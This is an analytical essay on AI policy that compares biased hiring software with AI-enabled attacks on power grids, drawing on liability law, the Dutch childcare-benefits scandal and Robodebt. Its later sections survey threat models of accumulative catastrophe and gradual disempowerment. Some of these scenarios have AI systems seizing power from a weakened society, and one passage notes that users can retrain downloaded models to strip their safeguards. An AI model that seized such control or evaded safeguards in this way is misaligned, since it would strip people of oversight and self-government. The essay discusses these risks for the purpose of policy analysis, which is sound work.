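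The hackers who attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 took steps to slow the repairs, CISA concluded. The damage since 2022 has been far worse. Russia has repeatedly bombed switchyards, transformers and power stations, and by 2025 Ukraine had about a third of the generating capacity it had before the invasion. Ukrainian engineers have become very good at repairs, but new attacks keep cutting the power supply before they can fully restore it. Hackers would find it much harder to destroy as much equipment as these missile attacks have.

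Finally, someone has to pay for repairs, and in the US the government shares insurers' losses from certified acts of terrorism. Hermann reports in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, an article for actuaries, that the Government Accountability Office doubts that cyberattacks would readily qualify. Many may not be violent or dangerous enough, or may lack a clear aim of coercing the public or the government. After a very large cyberattack, insurers and their customers might therefore bear costs that the government would share after a bombing.

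### Released models cannot be recalled

A carmaker that finds a dangerous fault can ask owners to bring their cars back. CrowdStrike could send out a corrected file because its customers' computers regularly contact its servers. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers has even more control, since it can change the model or switch it off for everyone at once.

None of this works once people have downloaded a model's weights, and the developer may not know who has copies. Users can also retrain a downloaded model to weaken its safeguards. Theft creates the same problem for models the developer never meant to release.

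A recent case involving ordinary software gives a rough idea of how little a takedown achieves. The code-hosting site GitHub removed an open-source security-testing tool on 8 October 2026, after attackers began misusing it. According to ThreatRoundup, a count of exposed control panels for the tool between June and late November found 8,427, of which 7,596 (90%) were first seen after the takedown. Not all the panels belonged to attackers, and some may have been running for a while before anyone noticed them. Model weights are larger files and need more powerful computers, which might slow their spread, but people can copy them in the same way.

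Governments can still reduce the harm. They can order websites to stop hosting a model and cloud companies to stop running it, which would keep it from many casual users but probably not from a determined criminal who already has a copy. They can also repair the weakness that the model exploits. If a released model is good at finding a certain kind of software flaw, operators can fix those flaws, which makes the model less dangerous even though every copy still exists. These fixes could take years in factories and power stations that can rarely shut down for maintenance. For a model that helps people make biological weapons, the equivalent would be vaccines, detection and controls on materials, which all take longer to develop than a software patch.

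The danger from one released model may also shrink as others catch up. Once criminals can get the same help from other models, recalling the first would achieve little. Some users also value weights because nobody can take them away. A hospital that runs a downloaded model, for instance, keeps it if the developer goes bankrupt.

### Catastrophic and existential

Some philosophers distinguish the worst outcomes from all others by whether recovery is possible. In 2002 Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), similarly defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, draws on both definitions. It calls a risk catastrophic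 if it affects about 10% of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. Its examples of past catastrophes include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people.

The resilience curve helps explain why Bostrom and Ord care so much about permanence. Suppose a war halves the world's output, which then recovers in a straight line over 100 years. The total loss is ½ × 50% × 100, or 25 years' worth of normal output. A permanent 10% reduction, probably too small for Bostrom to call drastic, would exceed that loss after 250 years and keep adding to it as long as people survived. An economist might reply that losses centuries away should count for less, and with a high enough discount rate the war would be worse.

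An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone. Grey and Segerie count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as one. They also cite an argument that the survivors of a collapse of civilisation would almost certainly rebuild eventually, so even a huge death toll does not guarantee an existential catastrophe.

Many people in AI policy use "catastrophic" differently and contrast catastrophic harms with recoverable ones, as Meta's framework did when it described catastrophic outcomes as potentially irreversible. Grey and Segerie count the 1918 flu as catastrophic even though humanity recovered from it. A policymaker who uses the word to mean "unrecoverable" would have to deny either that the flu was a catastrophe or that humanity recovered. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the problem by treating existential risks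 as a subset of catastrophic ones, so that people can recover from some catastrophes and not others.

The American statutes use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. Ten percent of the world's population is about 800 million people, nearly 16 million times the 51 deaths or serious injuries that California requires. Policymakers could avoid much of this confusion by using "catastrophic" only for size, and saying separately who would have to recover and how long it would take. For example, an attack that left a region short of electricity for two years could easily kill more than 50 people. The region might need a decade to recover, but humanity's long-term prospects would probably be much the same.

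## Does discrimination differ in kind from a takeover of infrastructure?

People who want a separate class for catastrophes sometimes argue that the hiring case and the grid case are different kinds of harm, so no amount of discrimination would call for the treatment that a takeover does. A full version of the argument has five premises about discrimination:

1. It falls on people separately, one decision at a time.
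2. It recurs often enough for people to measure it.
3. It has no adversary who adapts to the defence.
4. It leaves courts and regulators working.
5. Money can compensate for it.

A takeover of the grid seems to meet none of these conditions. Everyone in the region loses power at once, there are hardly any past cases to study, and attackers change their methods when defenders do. Officials may have no working phones or computers to respond with, and compensation can't bring back people who died. If this is right, governments can mostly leave discrimination to lawsuits but have to prevent takeovers.

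The premises could be true of typical cases even if the difference is only one of degree, which would shrink as discrimination became larger or better hidden. If the difference is one of kind, even the worst discrimination will lack the features of a takeover, so large and badly handled cases are the best test.

### One model, many employers

Discrimination is hard to separate from a takeover of infrastructure because many employers can use the same model. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms hiring from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use a shared algorithm or its own, less accurate evaluators. Each may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two can make worse hires overall than if both had used their own evaluators. Independent evaluators make different mistakes,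 so one firm can hire a strong applicant whom the other underrated.

Kleinberg and Raghavan focused on the quality of hires, but shared mistakes matter even more to the applicant. Suppose each of ten employers has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a qualified woman. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about 1 in 10 million. If they all use one model that scores her the same way, that chance is 20%. The same arithmetic applies to ten utilities that share one software flaw.

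The pymetrics data showed that real hiring falls between those extremes. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and others, 2022) found in earlier experiments that training models on the same data reliably made them fail the same people. Building them on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether one vendor's software links employers' decisions closely enough for applicants to sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim that Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed in May 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a summary of court filings. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability, which Workday says would "sweep in millions of applicants".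 Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that the judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday is headquartered there. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked her to reject the proposed classes and break up the age group. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after the case began. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

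Workday argues largely that any harm was separate from one job to the next. It says in its filings that the three disputed features were built by two companies on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so Workday argues that a court could judge the software's role only job by job. It adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That would be only weak evidence against the plaintiffs, because the two groups of employers could still have rejected applicants at very different rates.

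If the judge agrees with Workday that the decisions were separate, most of the 15,000 would have to sue alone, and few could afford to. The first premise denies that mass discrimination is a shared harm, but lawsuits are a practical remedy for it only when courts treat it as one.

Part of the premise does survive. One applicant's rejection doesn't usually cause another's, whereas a power cut also stops water pumps and card payments.

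### What ten quiet years prove

A frequent harm leaves better evidence than a rare one, even when both cost the same on average. Suppose biased hiring costs applicants $200 million every year, and a takeover of the grid, which would cost $20 billion, has a 1% chance of happening each year. The expected loss from each is then $200 million a year.

After ten years, the biased hiring has cost $2 billion, and researchers have had ten chances to measure it. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, the chance of none in those ten years is about 90% (0.99^10), so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the danger isn't real.

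A decade without a takeover of the grid should change a regulator's estimate of the risk only slightly. Say she begins by thinking it equally likely that the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%. A decade without a takeover has a 90.4% chance of happening if the risk is 1% and a 99.0% chance if it is 0.1%, so by Bayes' rule her confidence in the higher figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. To reject a 1% risk at the commonly used 5% significance level, she would need about 300 years without a takeover, and both the grid and the attackers would have changed many times by then.

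The objection to this premise is that people can measure discrimination but often don't. In the Workday case, the company says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained from Workday does not include it. The claim, on behalf of 15,000 people, has produced a great deal of evidence, but apparently not the ages needed to compare older applicants with younger ones. People also know more about takeovers than the example suggests. Operators can count attempted intrusions, stage mock attacks and study smaller successes such as the 2015 attack in Ukraine, though they learn more from these about how an attack might start than about how bad it could get.

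I think the premise still holds up better than the rest of the argument. A government can make discrimination measurable by requiring employers to keep the right records, but it can't do the same for infrastructure takeovers because there are too few past cases to study.

### Who adapts

When an operator blocks one way into a control system, attackers will look for another. Hiring software that is biased against women has no goal of rejecting them, so once a vendor has corrected it, there is no reason to expect it to work around the correction.

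But the people behind discrimination can adapt. In the American South, officials who lost a court case over one method of keeping Black citizens from voting often switched to another, such as a new literacy test. Congress concluded that suing over each method was too slow, so the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties to get federal approval before changing their voting rules. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement in 1966, but in 2013 it struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. The United States therefore used a before-the-fact rule against discrimination for almost fifty years.

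For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish, and found 18. The law largely leaves employers to judge whether their automated hiring tools are covered, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no such tool from one that has decided its tool isn't covered.

Some of the worst infrastructure failures have had no adversary either. The CrowdStrike outage and the Iberian blackout were accidents, and if an AI system running part of a grid malfunctioned, nobody would change tactics to prolong the damage. So this premise distinguishes attacks from accidents, and both infrastructure failures and discrimination can be either.

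### When the state does the harm

In the Netherlands, the institutions that should have stopped a discriminatory practice kept it going. Between 2004 and 2019, the tax office cut off parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) attributes the false accusations to an algorithm meant to detect fraud. The tax office admitted that it had also given 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality.

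The algorithm was only part of the problem. Much of the harm came from a rule, applied by human officials, under which a parent could lose the whole benefit over one small error.

A parliamentary committee found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (DutchNews.nl, December 2020). Parents could appeal, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule, so judges usually applied the same rule on appeal.

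From the mid-2010s, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared people's welfare payments with their yearly income in tax office records, spreading that income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including while unemployed, and so to owe money. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people this way. Robodebt is not an example of algorithmic discrimination, because it did not single out a protected group, but it shows how well institutions cope with a mass error by an automated system.

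They coped badly. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that the method was unlawful, but the government kept sending debt notices to everyone else. It did not appeal, which kept the rulings out of the published record. It stopped relying on the method in November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case in the Federal Court.

The institutions in both countries did recover. Inquiries published damning reports, courts awarded or approved compensation, and the Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. But they took about 15 years in the Netherlands and about four in Australia to stop the harm. Spain had almost all its electricity back within a day of the 2025 blackout. An attack would have to last a very long time, or keep recurring, to deny people a working court for as long as the Dutch parents went without a fair hearing.

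It is fairly safe to assume that courts and regulators will keep working when a company discriminates, as in the hiring case, because a private employer has no influence over the judge. The assumption is least safe when the state discriminates, because the same government may be running the system, defending it in court and deciding whether to obey the ruling.

### What money repaired

The Dutch government decided in 2020 to compensate the parents, and it still hasn't finished. By the end of 2025 it had recognised 43,753 victims and paid them just over €1.7 billion, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a list of ministers' answers to questions from the lower house of parliament. Parents with fully assessed files received about €40,400 on average, and about 60% of recognised victims received the minimum of €30,000. The whole recovery operation had cost about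 €6.9 billion.

Officials were slow to identify the victims. A quick first check missed 14,805 parents who were later accepted as victims, about a third of the final total. Courts imposed 17,937 deadlines for decisions on the recovery agency, and it missed 14,083 of them (79%). When members of parliament asked how many people had by then received enough help to get on with their lives, the minister replied that there was no quantitative answer.

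The target for finishing compensation is the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported that one of the routes to extra compensation was handling about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to handle at least 675. A parent who lost benefits in 2004 could wait 23 years for the last payment.

The government may also have compensated many people it had not wronged. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) cites sources who told the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 recipients were not real victims. These parents counted as victims because the tax office had supposedly stopped their benefits without sending them a letter, but its records showed that many had received one. If the sources are right, at least €600 million went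 to the wrong people. The ministry replied that it could not say how many people were wrongly compensated without reassessing every file. The harm was therefore very hard to measure afterwards, even though it happened tens of thousands of times and left a file each time.

Money helped the children least. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Some of those families might have lost custody anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused. But a child who was removed because of the debts can't get back those years at home. *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal* (Government of the Netherlands, 2023) describes free legal aid and a support team for parents whose children were removed, which may help to reunite families. *Children hurt in tax office benefits scandal will get compensation* (NL Times,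 2021) describes a plan to pay about 95,000 children between €2,000 and €10,000 each, depending on age.

A court in The Hague has now held that this may not be enough. In November 2026 it found the state liable to the children of one mother, from whom the tax office had reclaimed large sums over eight years. The office did this partly by deducting old debts from her other benefits, which compounded the family's financial problems. According to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court called the case exceptional, said its ruling did not cover every affected child, and did not yet have enough information to set the damages.

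Australia had an easier job, because it had mostly taken money and knew from whom. It refunded about A$750 million and paid A$112 million in a first settlement. In June 2026 a court approved a second, bringing the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The government had agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation, or A$3,800 each if the roughly 125,000 people covered shared it equally. Many of them still depended on means-tested benefits, which a lump sum could have reduced, so the government proposed exempting the payments from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). Parliament passed the bill within eight days, according to the dates in OPAX's record of its progress, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation)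 Bill 2026* (2026).

None of this could repair the worst losses. The royal commission on Robodebt heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

An American applicant in the hiring case might get less than either group. If she proves that software had a disparate impact but not that anyone meant to discriminate, Title VII allows a court to award her back pay or order the employer to hire her, but not to award damages for distress. She would also have to show that she would probably have got the job, and most applicants for most jobs would not have got it.

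Researchers disagree about whether the harm from biased hiring is reparable. In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) tested language models for bias and gave recruitment the same triple weight as medicine and law, because bias in those areas can do irreversible harm to individuals. They put education in a middle tier because they thought the effects of bias there were more reversible. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective, and they did not measure how well people recover.

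Compensation can cover part of the damage from both discrimination and a takeover of infrastructure. After a takeover, for example, it could pay for spoiled food, lost wages and burnt-out transformers. Both also cause harm that money cannot repair, and the extent of that harm depends more on what happened to people than on whether the cause was bias or an attack.

### Wrongs that a count of losses misses

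The philosophers Deborah Hellman and Sophia Moreau think discrimination is wrong for reasons that a comparison of losses leaves out. A bug in one company's software might reject 1,000 applicants at random, while another company's software marks down 1,000 women for being women. If each person loses $5,000, the total loss is $5 million in both cases, but the women seem to have a complaint that the victims of the bug don't have.

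Hellman argues in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008) that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, meaning that it treats them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans someone depends on what it means in a particular society with a particular history. An act can be demeaning even if the person doing it doesn't intend it to be and the victim doesn't feel demeaned.

Moreau, in *Faces of Inequality* (2020), thinks discrimination can wrong people in several ways. It can help keep a group in an inferior position. It can deprive people of what she calls deliberative freedom, the freedom to make choices without always having to allow for how others will react to their race or sex. It can also deny people a basic good, such as work or housing, that they need to take part in society as equals. A disabled job seeker who doesn't apply for certain jobs because she expects the software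 to reject her has lost some deliberative freedom, even though no dataset records a rejection.

Hellman's account is harder to apply to software. If a model downgrades women because of a correlation nobody has noticed, it isn't obvious that anyone has expressed anything about their worth. Moreau's point about basic goods doesn't have this difficulty, because someone rejected by every local employer has lost access to work whatever the reason. Kathleen Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary rejection by one employer may wrong nobody, but that the same arbitrary rule becomes a moral problem when it shuts a person out of a large part of the labour market.

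Other philosophers doubt that discrimination involves any wrong beyond harm. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), argues that discrimination is wrong, when it is wrong, because it makes people worse off. On this view, a loss of standing or freedom is another harm to add to the total, and discrimination seems different in kind only because such harms were left out. A regulator doesn't have to settle this, because on either view a test that counts only deaths and financial losses will undervalue discrimination.

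If Hellman or Moreau is right, discrimination differs in kind from an ordinary blackout, but that doesn't make it less serious. People who defend a separate class for catastrophes tend to infer that a different kind of harm deserves lower priority, and nothing in the philosophy supports that inference. The difference may be a reason to act earlier, because if compensation cannot fully make up for the wrong, there is more reason to prevent it. The EU's rule that harm to fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible also tends to favour earlier action.

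The Dutch compensation scheme shows how repairing a wrong can conflict with repairing a loss. After officials had spent years refusing to believe parents, the government decided to believe any parent who said no letter had arrived, even though its records could have contradicted some of them. This was a careless way to reimburse losses, but it makes more sense as an attempt to stop treating the parents as suspects.

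A takeover of infrastructure can also involve wrongs of this sort. If a hostile state took over a region's electricity and threatened to cut it off unless the residents obeyed, the residents would lose some of their self-government even if the power was never cut.

### When lawsuits are enough

A government has to choose between regulating to prevent a harm and letting victims sue afterwards, whatever kind of wrong the harm is. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard way of choosing in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Lawsuits have an advantage when companies know more than regulators about the risks they create and how to reduce them. Lawsuits can also be cheaper, because courts act only after a harm while inspectors have to check everyone. But the threat of lawsuits makes companies take enough care only if they can pay for the harm they cause and expect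 victims to sue. When either condition fails, Shavell thinks the case for regulation is stronger, and he expects a mixture of the two to work best for many risks.

In the hiring case, the vendor knows far more about its own models than any regulator does, and it can probably pay damages. The main obstacle to liability is that applicants may not sue. Suppose an applicant lost a 5% chance of a job that would have paid her $10,000 more than the one she ended up with. Her expected loss is $500, much less than a lawyer would cost, and she may never find out that software scored her. A group claim can solve the cost problem if the court allows one, but it can't help people who don't know they have a claim.

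In the grid case, plenty of people would sue, but the defendant couldn't pay for all the harm. If the $20 billion takeover has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $200 million a year. An AI developer worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, even if a court would hold it responsible for all the harm, so its expected liability is $20 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it to society but would leave the company $30 million a year worse off. The gap would be smaller for the biggest AI companies, which are worth far more than $2 billion, but a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any company.

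Neither case meets all of Shavell's conditions, so lawsuits alone are too weak for both. Kolt (2024) similarly argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, which covers a wider range of harms, that companies have little reason to prevent harm they spread thinly across society because they do not bear its cost. His "black swans" are rare, hard-to-predict events with extreme effects, but he sees them as arising from the same untrustworthy systems that already produce biased lending and sentencing tools.

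Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way for lawsuits to deter even catastrophes whose damage no company could pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should hold developers strictly liable for harm from especially dangerous AI, so that victims need not prove carelessness, and should award punitive damages after smaller incidents that could easily have been much worse. The extra amount would reflect the part of the larger risk that nobody could insure against or collect damages for. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

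The same takeover can illustrate his method. Suppose the flaw that might allow it also causes one smaller incident a year, which costs $10 million. If the takeover happened, $18 billion of the loss would go unpaid because the developer has only $2 billion. With a 1% chance of takeover each year, the expected unpaid loss is $180 million a year. A court would therefore add $180 million in punitive damages to each $10 million award. The developer would now expect to pay $190 million a year for the smaller incident and $20 million towards the takeover. The total of $210 million equals the whole expected harm, which makes the $50 million safeguard well worth buying.

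The calculation depends on knowing the 1%, which could not be learned from ten quiet years, so a jury would have to rely on experts who disagree. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here the ratio is 18 to 1. The method also works only if smaller incidents with the same cause come before the catastrophe. If the first serious failure is the takeover itself, there will have been no earlier incident to sue over. I think Weil's proposal is a useful addition to safety rules for takeovers, but it can't replace them.

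### Kind or degree?

Most features that are supposed to separate discrimination from a takeover of infrastructure vary more within each category than between the two. If a hacker takes over the heating controls of one office building for an afternoon, a few hundred people are cold, but the courts still function and the victims can claim for a lost day's work. The Dutch tax office harmed tens of thousands of families for 15 years while judges acquiesced, and some of the damage is permanent. On the features that matter for choosing a remedy, the office hack is much closer to a CV filter that an employer corrects the next day, and the Dutch scandal is closer to a disaster.

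The premise about measurement is the most reliable of the five, and it justifies using different methods for the two harms. Regulators can wait for data on hiring if they require someone to collect it, but they can't wait for data on successful takeovers of the grid. The premise about adversaries matters whenever there is an adversary, including a discriminator who keeps changing the rules. The other three describe discrimination at its most manageable, with one employer, an honest court and mainly lost wages.

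A large attack on infrastructure could do its damage much faster than discrimination is likely to. It could disable power, payments and communications in a single night, before any court or regulator could react. The Dutch scandal did its damage over years, so officials had many chances to stop it. This difference in speed is one of degree, but it is very large, and it is a better reason to treat the grid case separately than the idea that discrimination is easy to put right.

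## When repairable harms add up to something that cannot be repaired

A slow harm gives people time to stop it, but only while they still have courts, regulators and records to use. Some researchers argue that many small AI harms could gradually destroy people's ability to stop such harms. If they are right, policymakers cannot simply divide harms into catastrophes and repairable harms, because some catastrophes would be accumulative harms. An accumulative harm is serious damage built up from many harms that people could have repaired individually but did not repair in time. Laws that count only the loss from a single incident would mostly miss it.

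### How small harms could weaken a society

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" AI catastrophes from "accumulative" ones. The decisive type is the one people usually picture, a sudden event such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In her account of the accumulative type, AI systems cause local damage that spreads through connected parts of the economy and politics. The failures then make one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Finally, society becomes so fragile that a modest shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

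She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fakes have overwhelmed public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and discriminatory profiling is widespread. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

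The trigger is a much larger version of the grid case, which suggests a link between the two classes of harm. A society can recover from a blackout if people trust official instructions and repair crews turn up, but the same blackout could ruin a society that had already lost that trust and those crews. So whether an attack on the grid becomes a catastrophe may depend partly on harms that policymakers had classed as non-catastrophic.

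The first three steps are fairly easy to believe, since failures already spread through power grids and financial markets. There is much less evidence that the collapse would be permanent, and earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, noting that Covid-19 began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but most economies recovered from it within a few years. She does not try to locate the critical thresholds, and she lists the early warning signs as an open question.

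Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, explains in more detail how one harm could make the next harder to deal with. His argument is that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that together they will do much more damage than they would separately, and that the result will be an existential catastrophe. He thinks harms can interact by reducing society's capacity to respond, in four ways:

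- unemployment and inequality cause unrest, which weakens the state;
- dealing with one set of harms uses up the money and staff needed for others;
- rich people can protect themselves, so they have less reason to fix the problem;
- disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

Harms that can each be repaired could still build up faster than an institution can repair them. Suppose a regulator can investigate 1,000 complaints a month. If 900 arrive each month, it keeps up. If 1,100 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 a month, and after five years 6,000 people are waiting. Each complaint is as easy to resolve as before, but with 22% more of them arriving, the regulator never catches up.

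Some of the harms on Bales's list, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, are already happening. The interactions between harms are plausible too, but he deliberately focuses on those that make things worse. A dramatic AI accident might instead lead to regulation that prevents other harms.

Bales calls the final step, to existential catastrophe, speculative. He suggests that a few people, companies or states might gain lasting control, that people might hand most decisions to AI systems with narrow goals, or that AI systems might seize power from a society too weak to resist. The first outcome requires some states to become much stronger, while most of the interactions make states weaker. Bales says both could happen, in different places or one after the other, but that adds another uncertain step to a long chain. He claims only that existential catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate.

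### Losing influence without an obvious harm

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which nobody needs to suffer an obvious harm at first. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need people's work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP.

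If AI does most work better or more cheaply, companies and governments will replace people with it, and competitors will overtake those that refuse. People then earn less and pay less tax. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states funded by oil. Companies can also use their new wealth to push laws and culture towards more automation.

Attempts to fix one part of this can weaken another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people become dependent on the state while the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose the ability to influence what happens to them, and lose it permanently, though they might be quite well off for much of the process.

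This is hard for a regulator to deal with because each decision to use AI may be lawful, sensible and popular, so there may be nobody to complain and nothing for a court to put right. In the hiring case, someone an employer wrongly rejects at least has a complaint.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world use of language models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI agents. If so, governments might have some time to see who is losing influence while many people still have jobs and bargaining power.

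The argument is weakest where it moves from a loss of influence to a permanent, worldwide loss. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. They say little about strikes, political movements and open conflict, such as English textile workers smashing machines in 1811 and 1812 or American screenwriters striking partly over AI. They also say little about countries taking different paths. European labour protections, for example, might soften the effects of job losses that would cause more trouble in the United States.

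Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance, but think that AI-run surveillance and security forces could suppress it, and that countries that held back would lose ground to the rest. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking, a past form of resistance, was often short-lived. But for the loss to be permanent and global, resistance would have to fail in every major country and never succeed later. I think Jedlička is right that nobody has shown that this would happen.

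### The Systemic Irreversibility Baseline

Duseja (2026), in *Beyond Remediation*, proposes the Systemic Irreversibility Baseline, a rule for deciding when a government should stop relying on repair alone. The rule comes from a single-author preprint and is not an established framework, so its credibility depends on its argument.

Under the Baseline, a harm is "effectively irreversible" if "restoration to functional equivalence is not feasible within governance-relevant time horizons". Functional equivalence means things work as well as they did before, even if they are not exactly the same. The rule then assigns each harm to one of four tracks. In the table, the faulty hiring software is a hypothetical addition, and the other examples are based on Duseja's.

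| Kind of harm | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restorable harm from a product | ordinary remedies, such as correction and compensation | faulty software rejects applicants, and the employer reconsiders them |
| Irreversible but local harm from a product | strict liability | an AI-generated accusation ruins one person's reputation |
| Irreversible harm from a product to a whole social system | precautionary design requirements | synthetic misinformation destroys trust in accurate news |
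| Job losses from AI that works as intended | economic policy, such as retraining | software replaces most of a region's clerical workers |

A harm reaches the third track only if it also damages trust or credibility in many settings and spreads faster than anyone can correct it. Duseja would then require four precautions: human oversight that leaves a record, limits on how uncertain an automated decision may be, interfaces that make users pause, and a way to trace where content came from.

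The Baseline improves on a two-way split at least by separating a permanent loss to one person from a permanent loss to society and giving each its own response. It also reflects the fact that a government can't fix mass unemployment the way it would deal with a faulty product.

However, the definition doesn't say how long a "governance-relevant" period is. Whoever chooses the period can therefore decide the track before looking at the evidence, and the IPCC's "time scale of interest" has the same weakness.

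A regulator would also have to apply the rule to forecasts, because a harm can no longer be prevented once it is irreversible. Those forecasts require knowing where the threshold is, and the threshold's location is the main gap in Kasirzadeh's account.

The Baseline also does not automatically account for accumulated harm. A regulator who assessed wrongful rejections one at a time would put each on the first track, no matter how many came before it, so the rule would work only if someone also assessed the total.

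Some of the examples support the precautionary track better than others. Defamation usually belongs on the second track, though a false claim that spreads widely enough might move to the third. Displaced workers' losses belong on the fourth because of their cause, whether or not the workers can recover. That leaves misinformation as the main case for precaution. Psychologists have found that people often keep relying on a false claim after a correction, but that doesn't show that a whole society would lose the ability to correct its mistakes.

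### The hiring case, several years on

The hiring case shows more concretely how repair could become harder. Suppose many employers keep using the same biased model for several years and regularly retrain it.

The first problem is that the model's decisions become its training data. The vendor pymetrics trained each model on a job's current employees, so if an earlier model had helped choose those employees, a new one would learn to favor similar people. *Secondary Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes this as path-dependent training data, because a model that predicts past hiring decisions also inherits their biases.

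Employers can't easily notice the mistake, because they don't see how rejected applicants would have performed. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used a dataset of 48,719 applicants from before 2018, of whom only 2,617 (about 5%) had an interview. The researchers wanted to predict hiring potential but could observe it only for the applicants who were interviewed. A common alternative is to count everyone without an interview as a failure, which treats the employer's past rejections as correct. The paper cites research showing that this tends to produce more bias against racial minorities.

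The second problem is that rejected applicants lose work history and skills. Suppose there are 1,000 men and 1,000 women, all equally qualified. Every employer uses the same model, which selects 600 of the men and 450 of the women, so the others stay out of work. Each year, one in five of those still qualified but out of work loses the skills the job requires. After three years, about 51% of the people without jobs are still qualified (0.8³). Including those with jobs, that leaves about 805 qualified men and 732 qualified women.

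If employers now switched to a perfectly accurate model, it would recommend 805 men and 732 women. Correcting the software would no longer undo the harm, because women would still do worse as a result of the earlier bias. Women's selection rate would be 0.91 times men's, which passes the four-fifths rule, and an employer could truthfully say that the model measured what the job required.

The third problem is that evidence of wrong rejections disappears. When employers decide independently, some people rejected by one will do well at another, which shows that the first employer was wrong. If all of them use the same model and reject the same people, there are few such examples. People who expect to be rejected may also stop applying, and then they do not appear in the selection rates.

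A vendor can preserve part of the evidence by keeping its old models and the applicants' data. Bommasani and colleagues could simulate applications to every job because the pymetrics models always gave the same score to the same input. But rerunning a model cannot show who would have been good at the job.

Researchers have found some ways to correct a system despite missing outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that simple fairness checks don't guarantee fairness when outcomes are known only for the people selected. It proposes estimating the missing outcomes and accounting for the uncertainty of those estimates. In partly simulated tests, this worked about as well as a method given everyone's true outcome. Employers can't check the estimates against true outcomes unless they occasionally give a chance to someone the model would reject.

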